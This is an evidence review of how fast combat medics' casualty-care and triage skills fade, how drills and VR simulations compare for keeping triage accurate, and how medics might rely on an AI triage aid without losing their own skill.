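Each percentage point of accuracy that medics lose when this aid is right cancels almost six points gained when it is wrong. Instructors should therefore include plenty of correct advice and score medics on how they handle both kinds. They should also tell trainees that the aid errs more often in the exercise than in real use, or the medics may come to trust it too little.

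## How fast do combat casualty care skills decline, and how often must they be refreshed?

Many emergency skills fall below a passing standard within six months of training, and some within one or two months. The evidence on mental skills conflicts, so it is less clear how quickly triage accuracy declines. Until a unit has tested its own medics, practicing triage about every three months is a reasonable starting point. Some hands-on skills need practice more often. Army Reserve medics take a refresher course every two years, which is not often enough for most of the skills researchers have tested.

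Skills fade this way with or without AI, but a unit that tests its medics only while they use an AI aid could miss the decline.

### How much people forget

*A Meta-Analytic Investigation of Procedural Skill Retention and Decay* (Tatel, 2023) reviews the main attempts to measure skill decay across many tasks. The best known is a 1998 meta-analysis by Arthur and colleagues of 189 results from 53 articles. People tested within a day of training had lost almost nothing, while those tested after a year or more had lost 1.40 standard deviations, which would put an average performer below about 92% of people who had just finished training.

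The estimates for shorter gaps are erratic. People tested within a week had lost about 1.0 standard deviation, but those tested after one to three months had lost only 0.65. People don't regain a skill by waiting, so the studies with short gaps probably used different kinds of tasks than the studies with longer gaps. Only 2% of the results came from tests more than a year after training, so evidence on long gaps was also limited.

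Tatel's own analysis covered more long gaps without practice but included only skills that involve physical movement. The version published as *Procedural skill retention and decay* (2025) drew on 457 reports. Without practice, accuracy fell by 0.08 standard deviations a month and speed by 0.06. People lost half the accuracy they had gained in training after about 6.5 months, and half the speed they had gained after 13 months.

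These averages are a poor guide to any one skill, because the length of the gap explained only about 14% of the variation in Tatel's accuracy results. The monthly rate also leaves out an early drop. The best-fit line for accuracy starts 0.25 standard deviations below the level at the end of training, so the predicted loss after three months is 0.48 standard deviations, about twice what the monthly rate alone implies.

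### Why some skills last longer

People seem to retain a skill better if they keep practicing after they can already do it, which psychologists call overlearning. Tatel cites a 1992 meta-analysis in which overlearning improved retention by a moderate 0.63 standard deviations. Arthur and colleagues found little sign of a benefit, but 87% of the studies they analyzed didn't report enough detail to show how much overlearning had taken place.

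How fast skills decline also depends on experience. *Evidence for recency of practice standards for regulated health practitioners in Australia* (Main and Anderson, 2023) describes a comparison of experienced surgeons and novices who had the same training in keyhole surgery. The surgeons kept most of the skill for 18 months, while the novices returned to their starting level within 6 to 18 months. Most medics have treated few real casualties, so their skills probably decline more like the novices' did.

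Even occasional use slows the decline. In Tatel's analysis, people who had a few chances to perform the task between training and testing lost accuracy 0.06 standard deviations a month more slowly, a large difference given the overall loss of 0.08 a month. Part of this difference may exist because people who use a skill at work had learned it better to begin with.

The evidence is mixed on whether medics forget longer procedures sooner. *Skill fade in Military Medical Training*, a review of airway skills, cites research suggesting that people can recall up to seven steps of a procedure from memory, depending on its complexity. That would imply that longer procedures are forgotten sooner. Tatel, however, found a weak tendency for skills to decline more slowly when tasks had more distinct steps. People may spend longer learning complicated tasks, which would help them remember. Units therefore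 can't assume that medics will retain a short procedure without practice.

### Surgical airways and other battlefield skills

The most detailed figures for a battlefield skill are for surgical cricothyroidotomy, in which the medic cuts through the front of the neck to open a blocked airway. Kraemer, Lopreiato and colleagues trained 89 novices to a demanding standard of at least nine of ten steps completed within 40 seconds. For *Retention of En Route Cricothyroidotomy Skills in Novice Providers* (2024), they brought some of the novices back to repeat the procedure in the same simulated evacuation helicopter.

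Seven of 22 people passed after six months, and 2 of 14 passed after a year. The typical time rose from 27.5 seconds at the end of training to 36 seconds at six months and 50 seconds at a year, and the median number of completed steps fell from ten to eight. In a third group, tested after two years, six of ten people passed, but all ten had taken a brief refresher several months before the test.

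Kraemer and colleagues recommend refreshing the skill at least every six months. Their results suggest that this is too long to keep medics above the standard, because about two-thirds had fallen below it by then. They retested nobody sooner, so the best interval could be anywhere under six months. However, a medic who fails the standard may still be able to help a casualty. For example, someone who completes eight steps in 45 seconds may still open the airway, depending on which steps are missing.

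The groups were small, partly because the pandemic and travel limits kept people from returning. The difference between the six-month and one-year pass rates could easily be due to chance. The refresher group's success is also hard to interpret because no group returned after two years without a refresher.

Skill with simpler airway devices also declines. Popp and Berry, in *Athletic Training Students Demonstrate Airway Management Skill Decay, but Retain Knowledge*, followed 25 students who had learned to insert breathing tubes through the mouth or nose. Over six months, their skill declined but their knowledge didn't. Main and Anderson likewise report that emergency airway skills decline four to six months after training.

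Records from real casualties can't show how quickly medics forget how to apply tourniquets. According to *An observational study of combat medics*, recent reviews found inadequate tourniquet placement and too little use of pain medication and tranexamic acid, a drug that reduces bleeding. But it is unknown how much of this came from gaps in knowledge or training. A medic may know where a tourniquet goes and still place it badly in the dark, or may not give a drug because it has run out.

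The measured decline also depends heavily on how proficiency is defined. If the surgical airway standard had required only eight steps in 60 seconds, many more people would have passed at six months. Mayo Clinic's *SD3 Education Research Study*, a military-funded project on 21 trauma skills, began from the problem that nobody had established what proficient performance was. Patel's slides from the same project, *Military-Civilian Partnership to Advance Standards of Performance*, say that procedural skills degrade within three to six months without structured refresher training, which is consistent with the airway results.

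### What civilian resuscitation studies add

Civilian resuscitation studies have tested people sooner after training. They are an imperfect substitute for military data on tourniquets, triage or needle decompression (releasing trapped air from the chest), but resuscitation also requires people to perform an urgent task correctly and quickly after months of not doing it.

*Cardiopulmonary Resuscitation (CPR) Competency Retention Among Registered Nurses* (AL-Helih, Al-Ruzzieh and colleagues, 2026) tested 265 nurses at a cancer center in Jordan. All passed a practical CPR test immediately after training. The researchers retested each nurse once, after one, three or six months. No more than about one in four passed at any of these points, even though some worked in critical care.

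That looks like a large loss of skill within a month. Some of the apparent loss may come from the first test, because people can often repeat what an instructor has just shown them without retaining it. The test was also strict, since a nurse who missed any one requirement, such as compression depth, needed remediation. A test given immediately at the end of a medic's course could likewise overstate how much the medic will retain.

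*Effect of repeat refresher courses on neonatal resuscitation skill decay* (McCaw, Gardner Yelton and colleagues, 2023) reports how many nursing students in the Philippines could begin ventilating a newborn with a bag and mask within 60 seconds of a simulated birth. In one group, 11 of 17 students could do this after training, but only 4 of 17 could two months later. In another, the number fell from 11 of 15 after training to 3 of 15 four months later. Their scores on a written test hardly changed.

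de Ruijter, Biersteker and colleagues (2014), in *Retention of first aid and basic life support skills*, retested 94 Dutch medical students about 11 months after a course of eight two-hour lessons. All had passed the original exam. Now only two passed both first aid and basic life support, and 64 failed both.

| Skill | People retested | Time since training | Passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surgical airway | 22 novices | 6 months | 32% |
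| Surgical airway | 14 novices | 12 months | 14% |
| CPR | Critical care nurses | 1 month | 17% |
| CPR | Critical care nurses | 6 months | 17% |
| CPR | General care nurses | 1 month | 26% |
| CPR | General care nurses | 6 months | 9% |
| Ventilating a newborn manikin in time | 17 nursing students | 2 months | 24% |
| Ventilating a newborn manikin in time | 15 nursing students | 4 months | 20% |
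| First aid and basic life support | 94 medical students | About 11 months | 2% |

The tests and pass marks differed between rows, so the table can't be used to rank which skills fade fastest. It does show that a course certificate is weak evidence of what someone can do a few months later.

In the Dutch study, more than 90% of the students who failed first aid still checked airway, breathing and circulation adequately. Most failures in basic life support came from poor compressions and ventilation. The quick checks in SALT resemble those the students remembered, although examining one patient is much easier than sorting forty.

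### What airline pilots forgot

Aviation research suggests that regular work with automation may not keep people in practice at manual skills. Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014), in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator with different amounts of automation. The pilots had flown an average of 623 hours in the past year, so they were in practice at flying in general. But only two said they at least sometimes practiced with the autopilot off and without the flight director, which shows the pilot which way to steer. None practiced navigating by radio beacons without a computer-drawn course.

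The pilots' hand-flying had held up well. During the arrival phase, with the autopilot and flight director off, they left the assigned course on 1 of 48 occasions and missed the assigned speed by more than 10 knots on 7 of 48. With the autopilot on, they did so 0 and 4 times, respectively. These differences could be due to chance.

Navigation without the flight computer went much worse. Only one of the 16 pilots completed the arrival, the approach and the aborted landing without a significant error. Seven misjudged the point at which to abandon the landing, six then flew the wrong heading, and three descended below the minimum safe altitude. Nearly all could still operate the radio equipment, but they made errors because they didn't keep checking the chart, working out where they were and deciding what to do next.

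The researchers also secretly switched off the system that announces instrument faults, then introduced faults. When the altimeter lagged, all 16 pilots remarked that something was wrong, but only 11 compared it with the other altimeters, and 12 strayed more than 300 feet from their assigned altitude. Similarly, a medic could notice that a tablet's label looks odd but not feel for a pulse.

Practice with instrument faults didn't clearly help. Seven pilots said that their airline's regular training at least sometimes included puzzling instrument readings, but they handled the three faults no better than the others. Casner and colleagues suggest that such training may cover only a few familiar failures. If so, medics who practice with wrong AI advice will need to see a wide variety of errors, or they may learn to recognize only the ones they practiced.

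During the aborted landing, pilots who steered by hand unexpectedly missed 12 of 32 speed assignments with the flight director and automatic throttle on, but only 2 of 32 with those aids off. Partial automation can apparently be harder to manage than none, at least during a few busy minutes. A triage aid that lost some of its sensors but kept displaying categories might cause similar trouble, so medics should practice with a partly working aid as well as with no aid.

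### Did automation cause the pilots' errors?

Casner and colleagues think that pilots lose navigation skill when they stop following what the automation is doing. They asked 16 pilots roughly every two minutes whether they were thinking about the flight. Those whose minds wandered more made more navigation errors, with a correlation of 0.56. But inattentive pilots might make more errors even if they had lost no skill, and 16 people are too few to measure the correlation precisely.

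*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026) calls the aviation research the best-established template for deskilling. The simulator study is weaker evidence than that description suggests, because it had no scores from before the pilots began to rely on automation and no comparison group of pilots who flew without it. Some of the errors may reflect an unfamiliar airport, a copilot told not to help, and faults that would challenge any crew.

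In 1971, Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer trained pilots in instrument flying and tested them again after four months without flying. The pilots kept most of their ability to scan instruments and handle the controls, but they got much worse at remembering procedures, keeping track of their position and recognizing abnormal situations. The experiment didn't show that automation causes the same decline in pilots who keep flying.

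### Would triage fade like navigation?

The pilots kept their physical skills but struggled with the thinking, which at first seems to contradict the finding that nursing and medical students kept their knowledge but lost their physical skills.

One likely reason is that the pilots had flown by hand for so long that they no longer had to think about it, whereas the students had barely learned to ventilate a manikin. Another is that "knowledge" means something different in the two cases. Students taking a written exam have to recognize or recall one fact at a time, while the pilots had to notice when a fact they knew became relevant in a changing situation. Four of them read an altitude from the chart aloud and then failed to descend to it.

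Triage depends on both kinds of skill. Finding a pulse is physical, and remembering the SALT questions is factual knowledge that may last for months. Deciding whether someone is likely to survive with the available resources and keeping track of which casualties need another look are closer to navigation. A medic might therefore pass a written test on triage and still sort a group of casualties badly.

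The meta-analyses suggest that performance declines faster on mental tasks than on physical ones. Arthur and colleagues found an average loss of 1.15 standard deviations on cognitive tasks and 0.75 on physical ones. However, their cognitive tasks included exercises such as memorizing nonsense syllables, which have little in common with judging a casualty. Tatel's rates apply only to tasks with a physical component.

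The type of practice may also matter. Main and Anderson describe surgical residents who took repeated skills tests during research time away from surgery. These residents made fewer errors on rule-based procedures than residents who hadn't taken the tests, but no fewer errors in their overall strategy for the operation. Drilling the SALT flowchart might likewise preserve a medic's ability to follow it, but not the judgment needed to decide who gets the only helicopter. Medics should practice with limited supplies and changing conditions as well as with casualty cards.

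### Predicting when to retrain

Armed forces have tried to predict skill decay so that they don't have to test everyone on everything. *User's Manual for Predicting Military Task Retention* (Rose, Radtke and colleagues, 1985) explains how to use a US Army task-rating aid. Trainers use the aid to estimate how well soldiers will retain a task and to schedule refresher training. According to CNA's *Measuring Learning Transfer*, a study of Navy training, the Army's researchers sorted tasks by the kind of mental processing they require.

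A task-based method is useful before anyone has collected scores, but it can't identify which medics have forgotten the most. Tatel's results also cast some doubt on the idea that people forget tasks with more steps faster.

The Air Force's predictive performance equation instead uses a person's training record to predict their next score, based on how much they have practiced, how long ago, and how far apart the sessions were. Spacing matters because people usually remember longer when they spread out their practice. For triage, a medic may have only one or two recorded exercises, which is little data for fitting the equation.

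A much simpler calculation can give a unit a first estimate. Suppose accuracy falls exponentially, which means by the same proportion each month:

A(t) = A₀ · e^(−kt)

Here A₀ is accuracy at the end of training, *t* is the number of months since then, and *k* is the rate of decline. Imagine medics who sort 90% of simulated casualties correctly after training and 75% six months later. The rate is:

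k = ln(90 / 75) / 6 ≈ 0.0304 per month

If the unit wants accuracy to stay at 80% or higher, the time available is:

t = ln(90 / 80) / 0.0304 ≈ 3.9 months

As a hypothetical but plausible example, if training had raised accuracy from 60% to 90%, losing half of the gain would bring it down to 75%. According to *Procedural skill retention and decay*, losing half of the gain takes about 6.5 months on average, but that figure is for physical skills.

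At the same rate of decline, medics who finished training at 95% would take 5.7 months to fall to 80%, and those who finished at 85% would take two months. Extra practice during the initial course could therefore reduce how often medics need refresher training.

The six-month score matters just as much, and a small unit can't measure it precisely. If the true figure were 70% instead of 75%, the average would fall to 80% after 2.8 months. When a unit averages 80%, many of its medics are below that level, so a unit that wants nearly everyone above it must retrain sooner.

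### How much does the shape of the curve matter?

Researchers disagree about whether skills decline at a steady rate. Tatel modelled the decline as a straight line, partly because the curves that fitted the accuracy results better implied that people sometimes improved without practice. Main and Anderson cite a review by Britain's General Medical Council, which found that skills decline steeply at first and more slowly later.

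For the invented medics, a straight line from 90% to 75% reaches 80% after four months, almost the same as the exponential estimate. A curve that drops quickly and levels off at 70% reaches 80% after three months. All three methods suggest an interval of three to four months because 80% lies between two scores that the unit has measured.

They diverge when the unit tries to predict further ahead:

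| Time since training | Exponential decline | Decline that levels off at 70% |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 82% | 80% |
| 6 months | 75% | 75% |
| 12 months | 63% | 71% |
| 24 months | 43% | 70% |

The 43% figure is probably too pessimistic, since medics are unlikely to forget everything they know about urgent injuries. But even on the more optimistic curve, a medic would spend most of a two-year interval well below the 80% target. Combat could come at any point in that interval, so a good score in the week after a course isn't enough.

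### Matching practice to the evidence

*Acquiring and Maintaining Technical Skills Using Simulation* (Sullivan, Elshenawy and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes three kinds of training after the initial course. Maintenance training is short, frequent sessions while the skill is still strong. Booster training is longer and less frequent, for people whose skill has started to fade but is still adequate. Refresher training is the most intensive, because it must rebuild a skill that has fallen below an acceptable level.

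For a medic, maintenance might mean sorting a dozen simulated casualties during an ordinary training day. A booster could be a half-day exercise shortly before deployment. The course reservists take every two years would usually count as refresher training in this sense, because many of the skills will have lapsed by then. Sullivan and colleagues recommend maintenance and booster training for emergency skills, since someone may need them before the next refresher.

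The Army also validates its medics' skills every year. An annual check is better than one every two years, but the airway results suggest that many medics would fail an unannounced test halfway through the year. If they practice intensively just before the validation, their scores won't measure how ready they were the month before.

Civilian resuscitation certification also lasts longer than the evidence supports, usually two years. AL-Helih and colleagues note that the American Heart Association also runs a program in which staff demonstrate CPR on a manikin every 90 days. Even that schedule may be too infrequent to keep most people at the full standard, judging by the nurses' results at one and three months.

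Aviation rules set different time limits for different skills. According to Casner and colleagues, US pilots can go almost two years without flying and still fly alone in good visibility. The limit is six months for instrument flying, which demands more thinking. The military could likewise set separate refresher intervals for medics' skills, with shorter ones for skills that fade fast or that a casualty needs immediately.

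Frequent practice doesn't have to take long. The newborn resuscitation refreshers in McCaw and colleagues' study lasted five to ten minutes. Students took an average of 84 seconds to start ventilation before the first refresher and 70 seconds before the second, two months later. They were still slower than the 60-second target, so one short session wasn't enough, but they seemed to be forgetting less. Sullivan and colleagues cite a program in Tanzania where staff practiced for three to five minutes a week. Newborn deaths in the first 24 hours fell after it began, although a before-and-after comparison can't rule out other causes.

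Results for infrequent refreshers are less encouraging. The Dutch medical students had refresher training after their first retest, but only 3 of 66 passed both parts about 15 months later. They might have done worse without the refresher.

A fixed refresher schedule wastes some medics' time and leaves others unprepared. Sullivan and colleagues describe a compromise in which everyone takes a test at a set interval, and those who pass can skip the training. For triage, a unit could start by testing medics every three months, with the AI aid off and before any coaching. The unit could try a longer interval if nearly all of them still met the standard, but it would need a shorter one, or better initial training, if many failed.

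## Which drills and simulations keep mass-casualty triage accurate?

Several kinds of drill seem to improve triage accuracy soon after training, and none has proved clearly better than the others. The evidence supports repeated practice more than expensive equipment. But few studies have retested people months later, and none reviewed here has compared how accurately responders with different training sort real casualties. A unit can reasonably choose a cheap drill it can run often, provided medics also get some hands-on practice on a body.

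### What each format exercises

In card sorting, a medic reads a short description of each casualty and picks a triage category. This takes minutes and costs almost nothing, but the medic practices only the triage rules, because the card already states whether the casualty has a pulse.

Tabletop exercises add a scenario, often with a map and an instructor who introduces new events. Prashanth, AlRahma and colleagues (2026), in *Design, Facilitation, and Evaluation of Tabletop Exercises for Prehospital Mass Casualty Preparedness*, reviewed 13 studies and found that these exercises varied greatly. Two studies had people practice applying triage rules, seven trained people to make decisions as an incident unfolded, and four tested how organizations such as hospitals, police and fire services worked together. A unit that wants more accurate triage should make sure its medics sort casualties during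 the exercise, since a team can spend two hours discussing command and transport without sorting any.

Live exercises use actors or manikins with simulated wounds. The medic has to move between casualties, find the signs of injury and cope with noise and confusion. *The Potential of Virtual and Mixed Reality for Training Medical First Responders* (Baetzner, 2025) calls live exercises the gold standard but notes that they are rare. In a German survey of 1,993 responders, only 73% had ever taken part in a live exercise that included triage.

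Screen-based games present similar decisions on an ordinary computer. In virtual reality (VR), a headset surrounds the trainee with a simulated scene, and the trainee uses hand-held controllers to treat the casualties. Mixed reality can add a physical manikin in the same position as the virtual casualty, so the trainee feels a body where the headset shows one. According to CORDIS, the European Union's research information service, a European project called MED1stMR built such a system, which lets trainees practice lifesaving procedures on the manikin.

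### Accurate today, in six months, or in a real attack?

A drill may make people more accurate that day without keeping them accurate for months, and accuracy in a drill may not carry over to real casualties. Most studies measure only the immediate improvement. The table counts the studies that measured more than that in three reviews: Prashanth and colleagues; *Extended reality training for mass casualty incidents* (Cardós-Alonso, Otero-Varela and colleagues, 2024); and *Management of mass casualty incidents* (Suda, Franke and colleagues, 2025). Some studies appear in more than one review.

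| Training reviewed | Studies | Retested people's knowledge or skill after a month or more | Looked at work with real casualties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tabletop exercises | 13 | 0 | 1 |
| Virtual, mixed and augmented reality | 18 | 2 | 0 |
| Triage training of any kind | 7 | 2 | 0 |

The one study of real casualties concerned the 2017 Manchester Arena bombing, which happened soon after an exercise about a suicide bombing and gun attack that Skryabina and colleagues had studied. Participants said they had used what they learned, and the researchers also reported that casualties were better distributed across the health system. But the study had no comparison group and didn't measure whether the exercise made triage more accurate. Prashanth and colleagues count a second study as evidence of changed behavior at work, but its participants had taken on new roles such as preparedness coordinator.

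The retention studies are only slightly more informative. The virtual-reality review includes two: one tested knowledge after two months, and the other retested triage after three to six months, but only ten students returned. Another study in that review telephoned students after a year and a half, which can measure their confidence but not their ability to triage.

The two retention studies in Suda and colleagues' review are successive reports on the same German ambulance staff. The second, *Primary mass casualty incident triage* (Dittmar, Wolf and colleagues, 2018), tested them on dummies. At first, they chose the intended category for 84% of casualties. The 22 who returned after about 15 months scored 77%. At about 25 months, 19 people scored 86% after a one-hour refresher.

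This decline is much slower than the one researchers have found for surgical airway skills. But most of the original participants never returned, and those who did may have been the most motivated. Ambulance staff also assess patients at work, which many medics don't do in peacetime. The rise after the refresher could be due to chance, although it is about as large as one would hope for from an hour's practice.

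Firefighters also seem to retain a short course well. In *Improved and sustained triage skills in firemen after a short training intervention*, one hour of SALT training improved their accuracy, and the improvement was still there six months later. The casualties were only described on paper, so the study shows that firefighters remembered how to apply the rules, but not that they could find a weak pulse at a noisy scene.

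### Trials that compare formats

The first four trials in the next table come from a summary by Suda and colleagues. The fifth comes from *A comparison of SIEVE, SORT, and START triage training effectiveness* (Chumvanichaya, Yuksen and colleagues, 2025).

| Participants | Formats compared | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 15 medical residents | VR and live actors | Performance rated 3.55 and 3.47 out of 5 |
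| 91 doctors, nurses and paramedics | Screen-based game and card sorting | 72% and 55% of people sorted all eight casualties correctly |
| 45 ambulance staff | Written cases and made-up casualties | 58% and 45% of "delayed" casualties correct |
| 29 paramedic students | VR and live simulation | Average of 7.97 and 8.52 casualties correct |
| 83 paramedic students | VR and tabletop exercise | 14.4 and 12.1 points on the hardest of three methods |

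The first trial, by Andreatta and colleagues in 2010, is too small to show that VR and live exercises work equally well. With only seven people in one group and eight in the other, the true difference could plausibly be 0.4 points in favor of VR or 0.3 points in favor of live actors.

In their trial of a screen-based game, also from 2010, Knight and colleagues tested both groups afterwards on the same simulated incident. Suda and colleagues report a statistically significant advantage for the game (p = 0.02), but call the trial's analysis unusual and note a direct financial conflict of interest. A simple comparison of 34 out of 47 people with 24 out of 44 gives a p-value of about 0.08, so the advantage is less certain than the reported result suggests.

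In the third and fourth trials, by Risavi and colleagues in 2013 and Mills and colleagues in 2020, everyone completed both formats, and the researchers compared their scores in each. This shows whether a format is easier, but not whether it teaches people more. Mills and colleagues found no significant difference between VR and live simulation. In Risavi and colleagues' trial, people did about equally well with "immediate" casualties in both formats, but they sorted 13 percentage points more of the "delayed" ones correctly on paper. A unit that tests its medics only on paper may therefore overestimate how well they would sort people.

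Chumvanichaya and colleagues' trial is the most useful because they assigned students to groups at random and tested everyone a week later on ten live actors. All the students had a 20-minute lecture. One group then did a 40-minute tabletop exercise in teams of four. Each student in the other group had a short introduction to the VR equipment and then spent 30 minutes using it alone.

The VR group scored higher than the tabletop group on Sort, a method that uses blood pressure, breathing rate and a coma score. The differences in scores on two simpler methods, Sieve and START, could be due to chance. VR students took about 35 seconds per casualty on Sieve, 48 on Sort and 33 on START, while tabletop students took about 34, 39 and 28. These time differences could also be due to chance.

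The better Sort scores may have come from practicing alone rather than from the headset. A student alone in VR has to sort every casualty, while one in a team of four can let someone else decide. A fairer test of the technology would give each student in the group that worked in teams their own set of cards. The scores also combined points for following the steps, doing them in order and reaching the right category, so they don't show how often each group under-triaged or over-triaged.

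Other studies suggest that training can make people faster. In *A concept for major incident triage*, the average time to triage everyone at a simulated incident fell from 22 minutes before a course to 10 minutes after it. The study covered only four courses and had no comparison group, so people may have been faster because it was their second attempt. In *Effects of virtual reality-based disaster simulation education on nursing students*, accuracy improved more with VR than in the control group, but the difference in speed could have been due to chance.

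### What the larger simulations found

*Virtual Reality Simulation for Assessment of Hemorrhage Control and SALT Triage Performance* (Kman, Way and colleagues, 2025), the largest VR study, tested 210 ambulance clinicians and 72 medical trainees in First VResponder, a simulation of a subway station bombing. After a brief lesson on SALT, the participants triaged and treated 11 virtual casualties. They chose the right category for 75.8% of casualties, over-triaged 10% and under-triaged 8.7%. They took 7.8 minutes on average to triage and treat everyone, or about 43 seconds per casualty.

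Each person completed the full scenario only once, so the study measured how well people triage but not whether VR improves it. Participants correctly sorted 96% of dead casualties but only 50% of "delayed" ones, a category that people also found difficult in Risavi and colleagues' trial.

Live exercises have produced similar or higher accuracy. In *Factors affecting the accuracy of prehospital triage application and prehospital scene time*, responders used START to sort 1,090 simulated casualties. They sorted 83.6% correctly, over-triaged 12.6% and under-triaged 3.7%. In *Improving preparedness for mass casualty incidents in hospitals*, hospital staff in a live exercise sorted 75.4% correctly. These figures can't be used to rank the formats because the casualties, triage methods and participants all differed.

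Triage may also be slower in real incidents than in any of these simulations. The hospital study cites research on the 2016 truck attack in Nice, where triage took an average of 147 seconds per patient.

In the MED1stMR project, Baetzner compared 34 people who trained in mixed reality with two live-exercise groups of 4 and 14. The mixed-reality group rated their learning as moderate, while the live groups rated theirs as high. The published version, *Mixed reality and real-life exercises for mass casualty incidents* (2025), reports that participants saw virtual training as a supplement to live exercises, not a replacement. These opinions are weak evidence of how accurately the participants would triage.

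There is even less evidence from military training. Eide, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *Immersive Virtual Reality Simulation for Tactical Mass-Casualty Triage*, studied usability, realism and decision-making in VR training for RAMP, a quick method based on mental state and pulse. Their observational study was not designed to show whether VR works better than other training. The British trials with medics in October 2025 used VR to study trust in an AI's decisions. No randomized trial appears to have compared triage drills for combat medics.

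### What a session costs

Live exercises need actors, props and a lot of planning, so researchers generally expect VR to be cheaper. Cardós-Alonso and colleagues cite the trial by Mills and colleagues as evidence of savings but don't give an amount.

VR can take a lot of instructors' time. A First VResponder session lasts about 30 minutes per person, including a debrief with an experienced educator. With one headset and one instructor, training 40 medics would take 20 hours. A 40-minute tabletop exercise for teams of four would take less than seven hours with one instructor, and card sorting for a whole class would take even less. VR saves more when it replaces a live exercise than when it replaces card sorting.

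### What makes practice work

Repeated practice has the best support. In a 2017 trial that Suda and colleagues review, Cicero and colleagues tested ambulance staff and paramedic students in two disaster drills. Between the drills, 26 people played a triage video game every week for 13 weeks, and 21 had no triage training. In the second drill, median accuracy was 90% for the players and 80% for the others. The trial was small and at high risk of bias, and it compared the game with no practice, so weekly card sorting might have worked just as well.

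Research on other emergency skills has had similar results. *Different Delivery Modalities of Virtual Reality Training in Emergency Medicine* (2026) found six studies that compared ways of delivering VR training. Repeated sessions spread over time improved retention and performance, while game elements, instructor-led sessions and manikins had no consistent additional benefit. None of the six involved prehospital care, and most participants were students, so the findings may not apply fully to medics.

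Medics also need an objective score, because people are poor judges of their own triage. *Mass Casualty Incident Training in Immersive Virtual Reality* (Baetzner, Hill and colleagues, 2025) tested 76 people with medical backgrounds in five VR scenarios. Ambulance staff and emergency physicians were more accurate and faster than the other participants, which suggests the test measured a real skill. But participants' ratings of their own performance were unrelated to their accuracy or speed.

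A score is most useful if medics keep practicing until they reach a fixed standard. This approach, called mastery learning, combines a checklist, specific feedback and repeated attempts (Gent and Kainth, 2022, *Simulation-based procedure training (SBPT) in rarely performed procedures*). The paper cites a review of resuscitation training in which such methods led to less skill decay than other teaching. Triage involves more judgment than a medical procedure, but instructors can still define a correct category for each simulated casualty and identify which check a medic missed.

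Cases should vary so that medics can't memorize the answers. The MED1stMR project recommends changing the scenario each time and matching it to the trainee's level. Baetzner and colleagues' scenarios range from four casualties on a clear day to 18 at night in fog. Variety is a sensible precaution, though none of these triage trials isolated its effect.

The case for adding stress to drills is weaker. Noise and time pressure make a drill more like combat, but medics may not learn more from it. Baetzner found that participants reported little stress even in the live exercises, so those exercises may have done little to prepare them. Gent and Kainth warn that too many distractions can overwhelm beginners. It makes sense to teach the triage method in calm conditions first and add darkness, shouting or radio traffic once medics can apply it.

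### What a headset leaves out

VR mostly trains decisions. In Baetzner and colleagues' scenarios, participants asked for a casualty's breathing rate and heard a recorded answer, but a medic on a battlefield has to count breaths under body armor or find a pulse with cold fingers.

Treatment is also much easier in VR. In First VResponder, participants choose equipment from a virtual bag and apply it with controllers. Among the ambulance clinicians, 87% controlled all the life-threatening bleeding, compared with 50% of the medical trainees. This shows that the successful participants could find the bleeding and choose a suitable treatment, but not that they could tighten a tourniquet around a wet, heavy leg. VR also doesn't reproduce the fatigue of dragging a casualty behind a wall. Cardós-Alonso and colleagues conclude that VR is more useful for practicing decisions than for practicing skills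 such as opening an airway.

Virtual simulations also lack human contact. Students in Mills and colleagues' trial said VR didn't reproduce the emotion of dealing with live actors. In Baetzner's study, mixed-reality participants felt almost as physically present as those in the live exercises, but they had much less sense of being with other people, mainly because they couldn't interact enough with the virtual patients. This could matter when a frightened casualty begs the medic not to move on to someone else.

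More realistic simulation isn't always worth the cost. Gent and Kainth cite a review in which it improved clinical performance only slightly, and the improvement could have been due to chance. They also warn that it can make beginners overconfident. A unit could use cards or VR to practice making decisions frequently, and manikins to practice hands-on treatments.

### A short manual drill

The following drill tests one medic at a time and takes about half an hour. It uses the current TCCC categories of urgent, priority and routine.

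1. **Set up 12 casualties.** Ten soldiers and two manikins lie or sit around a field or building. Four casualties are urgent, five are priority and three are routine, including one who is expectant. Each has a card listing signs that a healthy volunteer can't imitate, such as a missing wrist pulse.
2. **Remove the AI aid.** The instructor switches it off and takes it away, so the medic can't check its advice or wait for it to restart.
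3. **Give the medic 12 minutes.** The medic makes both triage passes, physically performs each check and gives every casualty a final category. An observer reads out a sign only after the medic has checked for it. The two manikins have heavy bleeding, and the medic must apply a real tourniquet to each.
4. **Score each category separately.** The observer also records missed treatments and how long the medic took to control the bleeding.
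5. **Debrief for about five minutes.** The instructor goes through every error and has the medic repeat the check that would have prevented it.
6. **Repeat with new cases.** The medic sorts a second set with the same number in each category. Anyone who is still below the standard practices again on another day.

To meet the standard, a medic could be required to categorize at least 10 of 12 casualties correctly, apply both tourniquets properly, and place no urgent casualty in a lower category. The next table shows a hypothetical medic's scores.

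| Correct category | Medic chose urgent | Medic chose priority | Medic chose routine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Urgent (4) | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Priority (5) | 2 | 3 | 0 |
| Routine (3) | 0 | 0 | 3 |

The medic sorted nine of 12 casualties correctly (75%). The under-triage rate was only 8%, but the medic missed one of the four urgent casualties (25%). The instructor should address that error first, then the two priority casualties whom the medic marked urgent.

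Drill scores are easier to compare when each drill uses the same mix of triage categories. Suppose a medic correctly sorts 50% of "priority" casualties and 85% of all others. With the same skill, the medic would average about 79% in a drill with two priority casualties out of 12, but about 68% in a drill with six.

Trials offer some support for several parts of this drill. Cicero and colleagues' results support frequent practice, and the German ambulance study gives weaker support for short refreshers. Risavi and colleagues' results are a reason to use simulated casualties as well as written cases. Scoring each category separately makes sense because people in two studies had particular trouble with "delayed" casualties, roughly the "priority" category here. The evidence for the debrief and the fixed standard comes mainly from research into other emergency skills.

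Twelve casualties in 12 minutes is a practical judgment. First VResponder participants needed about 43 seconds per casualty, so a minute each leaves time for a second pass and for applying real tourniquets. None of these trials compared practice with an AI aid on to practice with it off. Medics need a separate exercise with the aid on to practice spotting wrong AI advice.

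## Does committing to a judgment before seeing the AI's advice reduce errors?

Committing to a judgment first seems to reduce the errors that wrong AI advice causes, but it doesn't clearly reduce errors overall. People who have already answered often stick to their answer, which protects them from bad advice but also makes them benefit less from good advice. In one randomized trial, physicians made better diagnoses and plans when they saw the AI's opinion first. None of these experiments involved triage. For medics, the stronger argument for committing first may be that they stay in practice by sorting every casualty themselves before the aid helps.

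### How a commit-first triage screen would work

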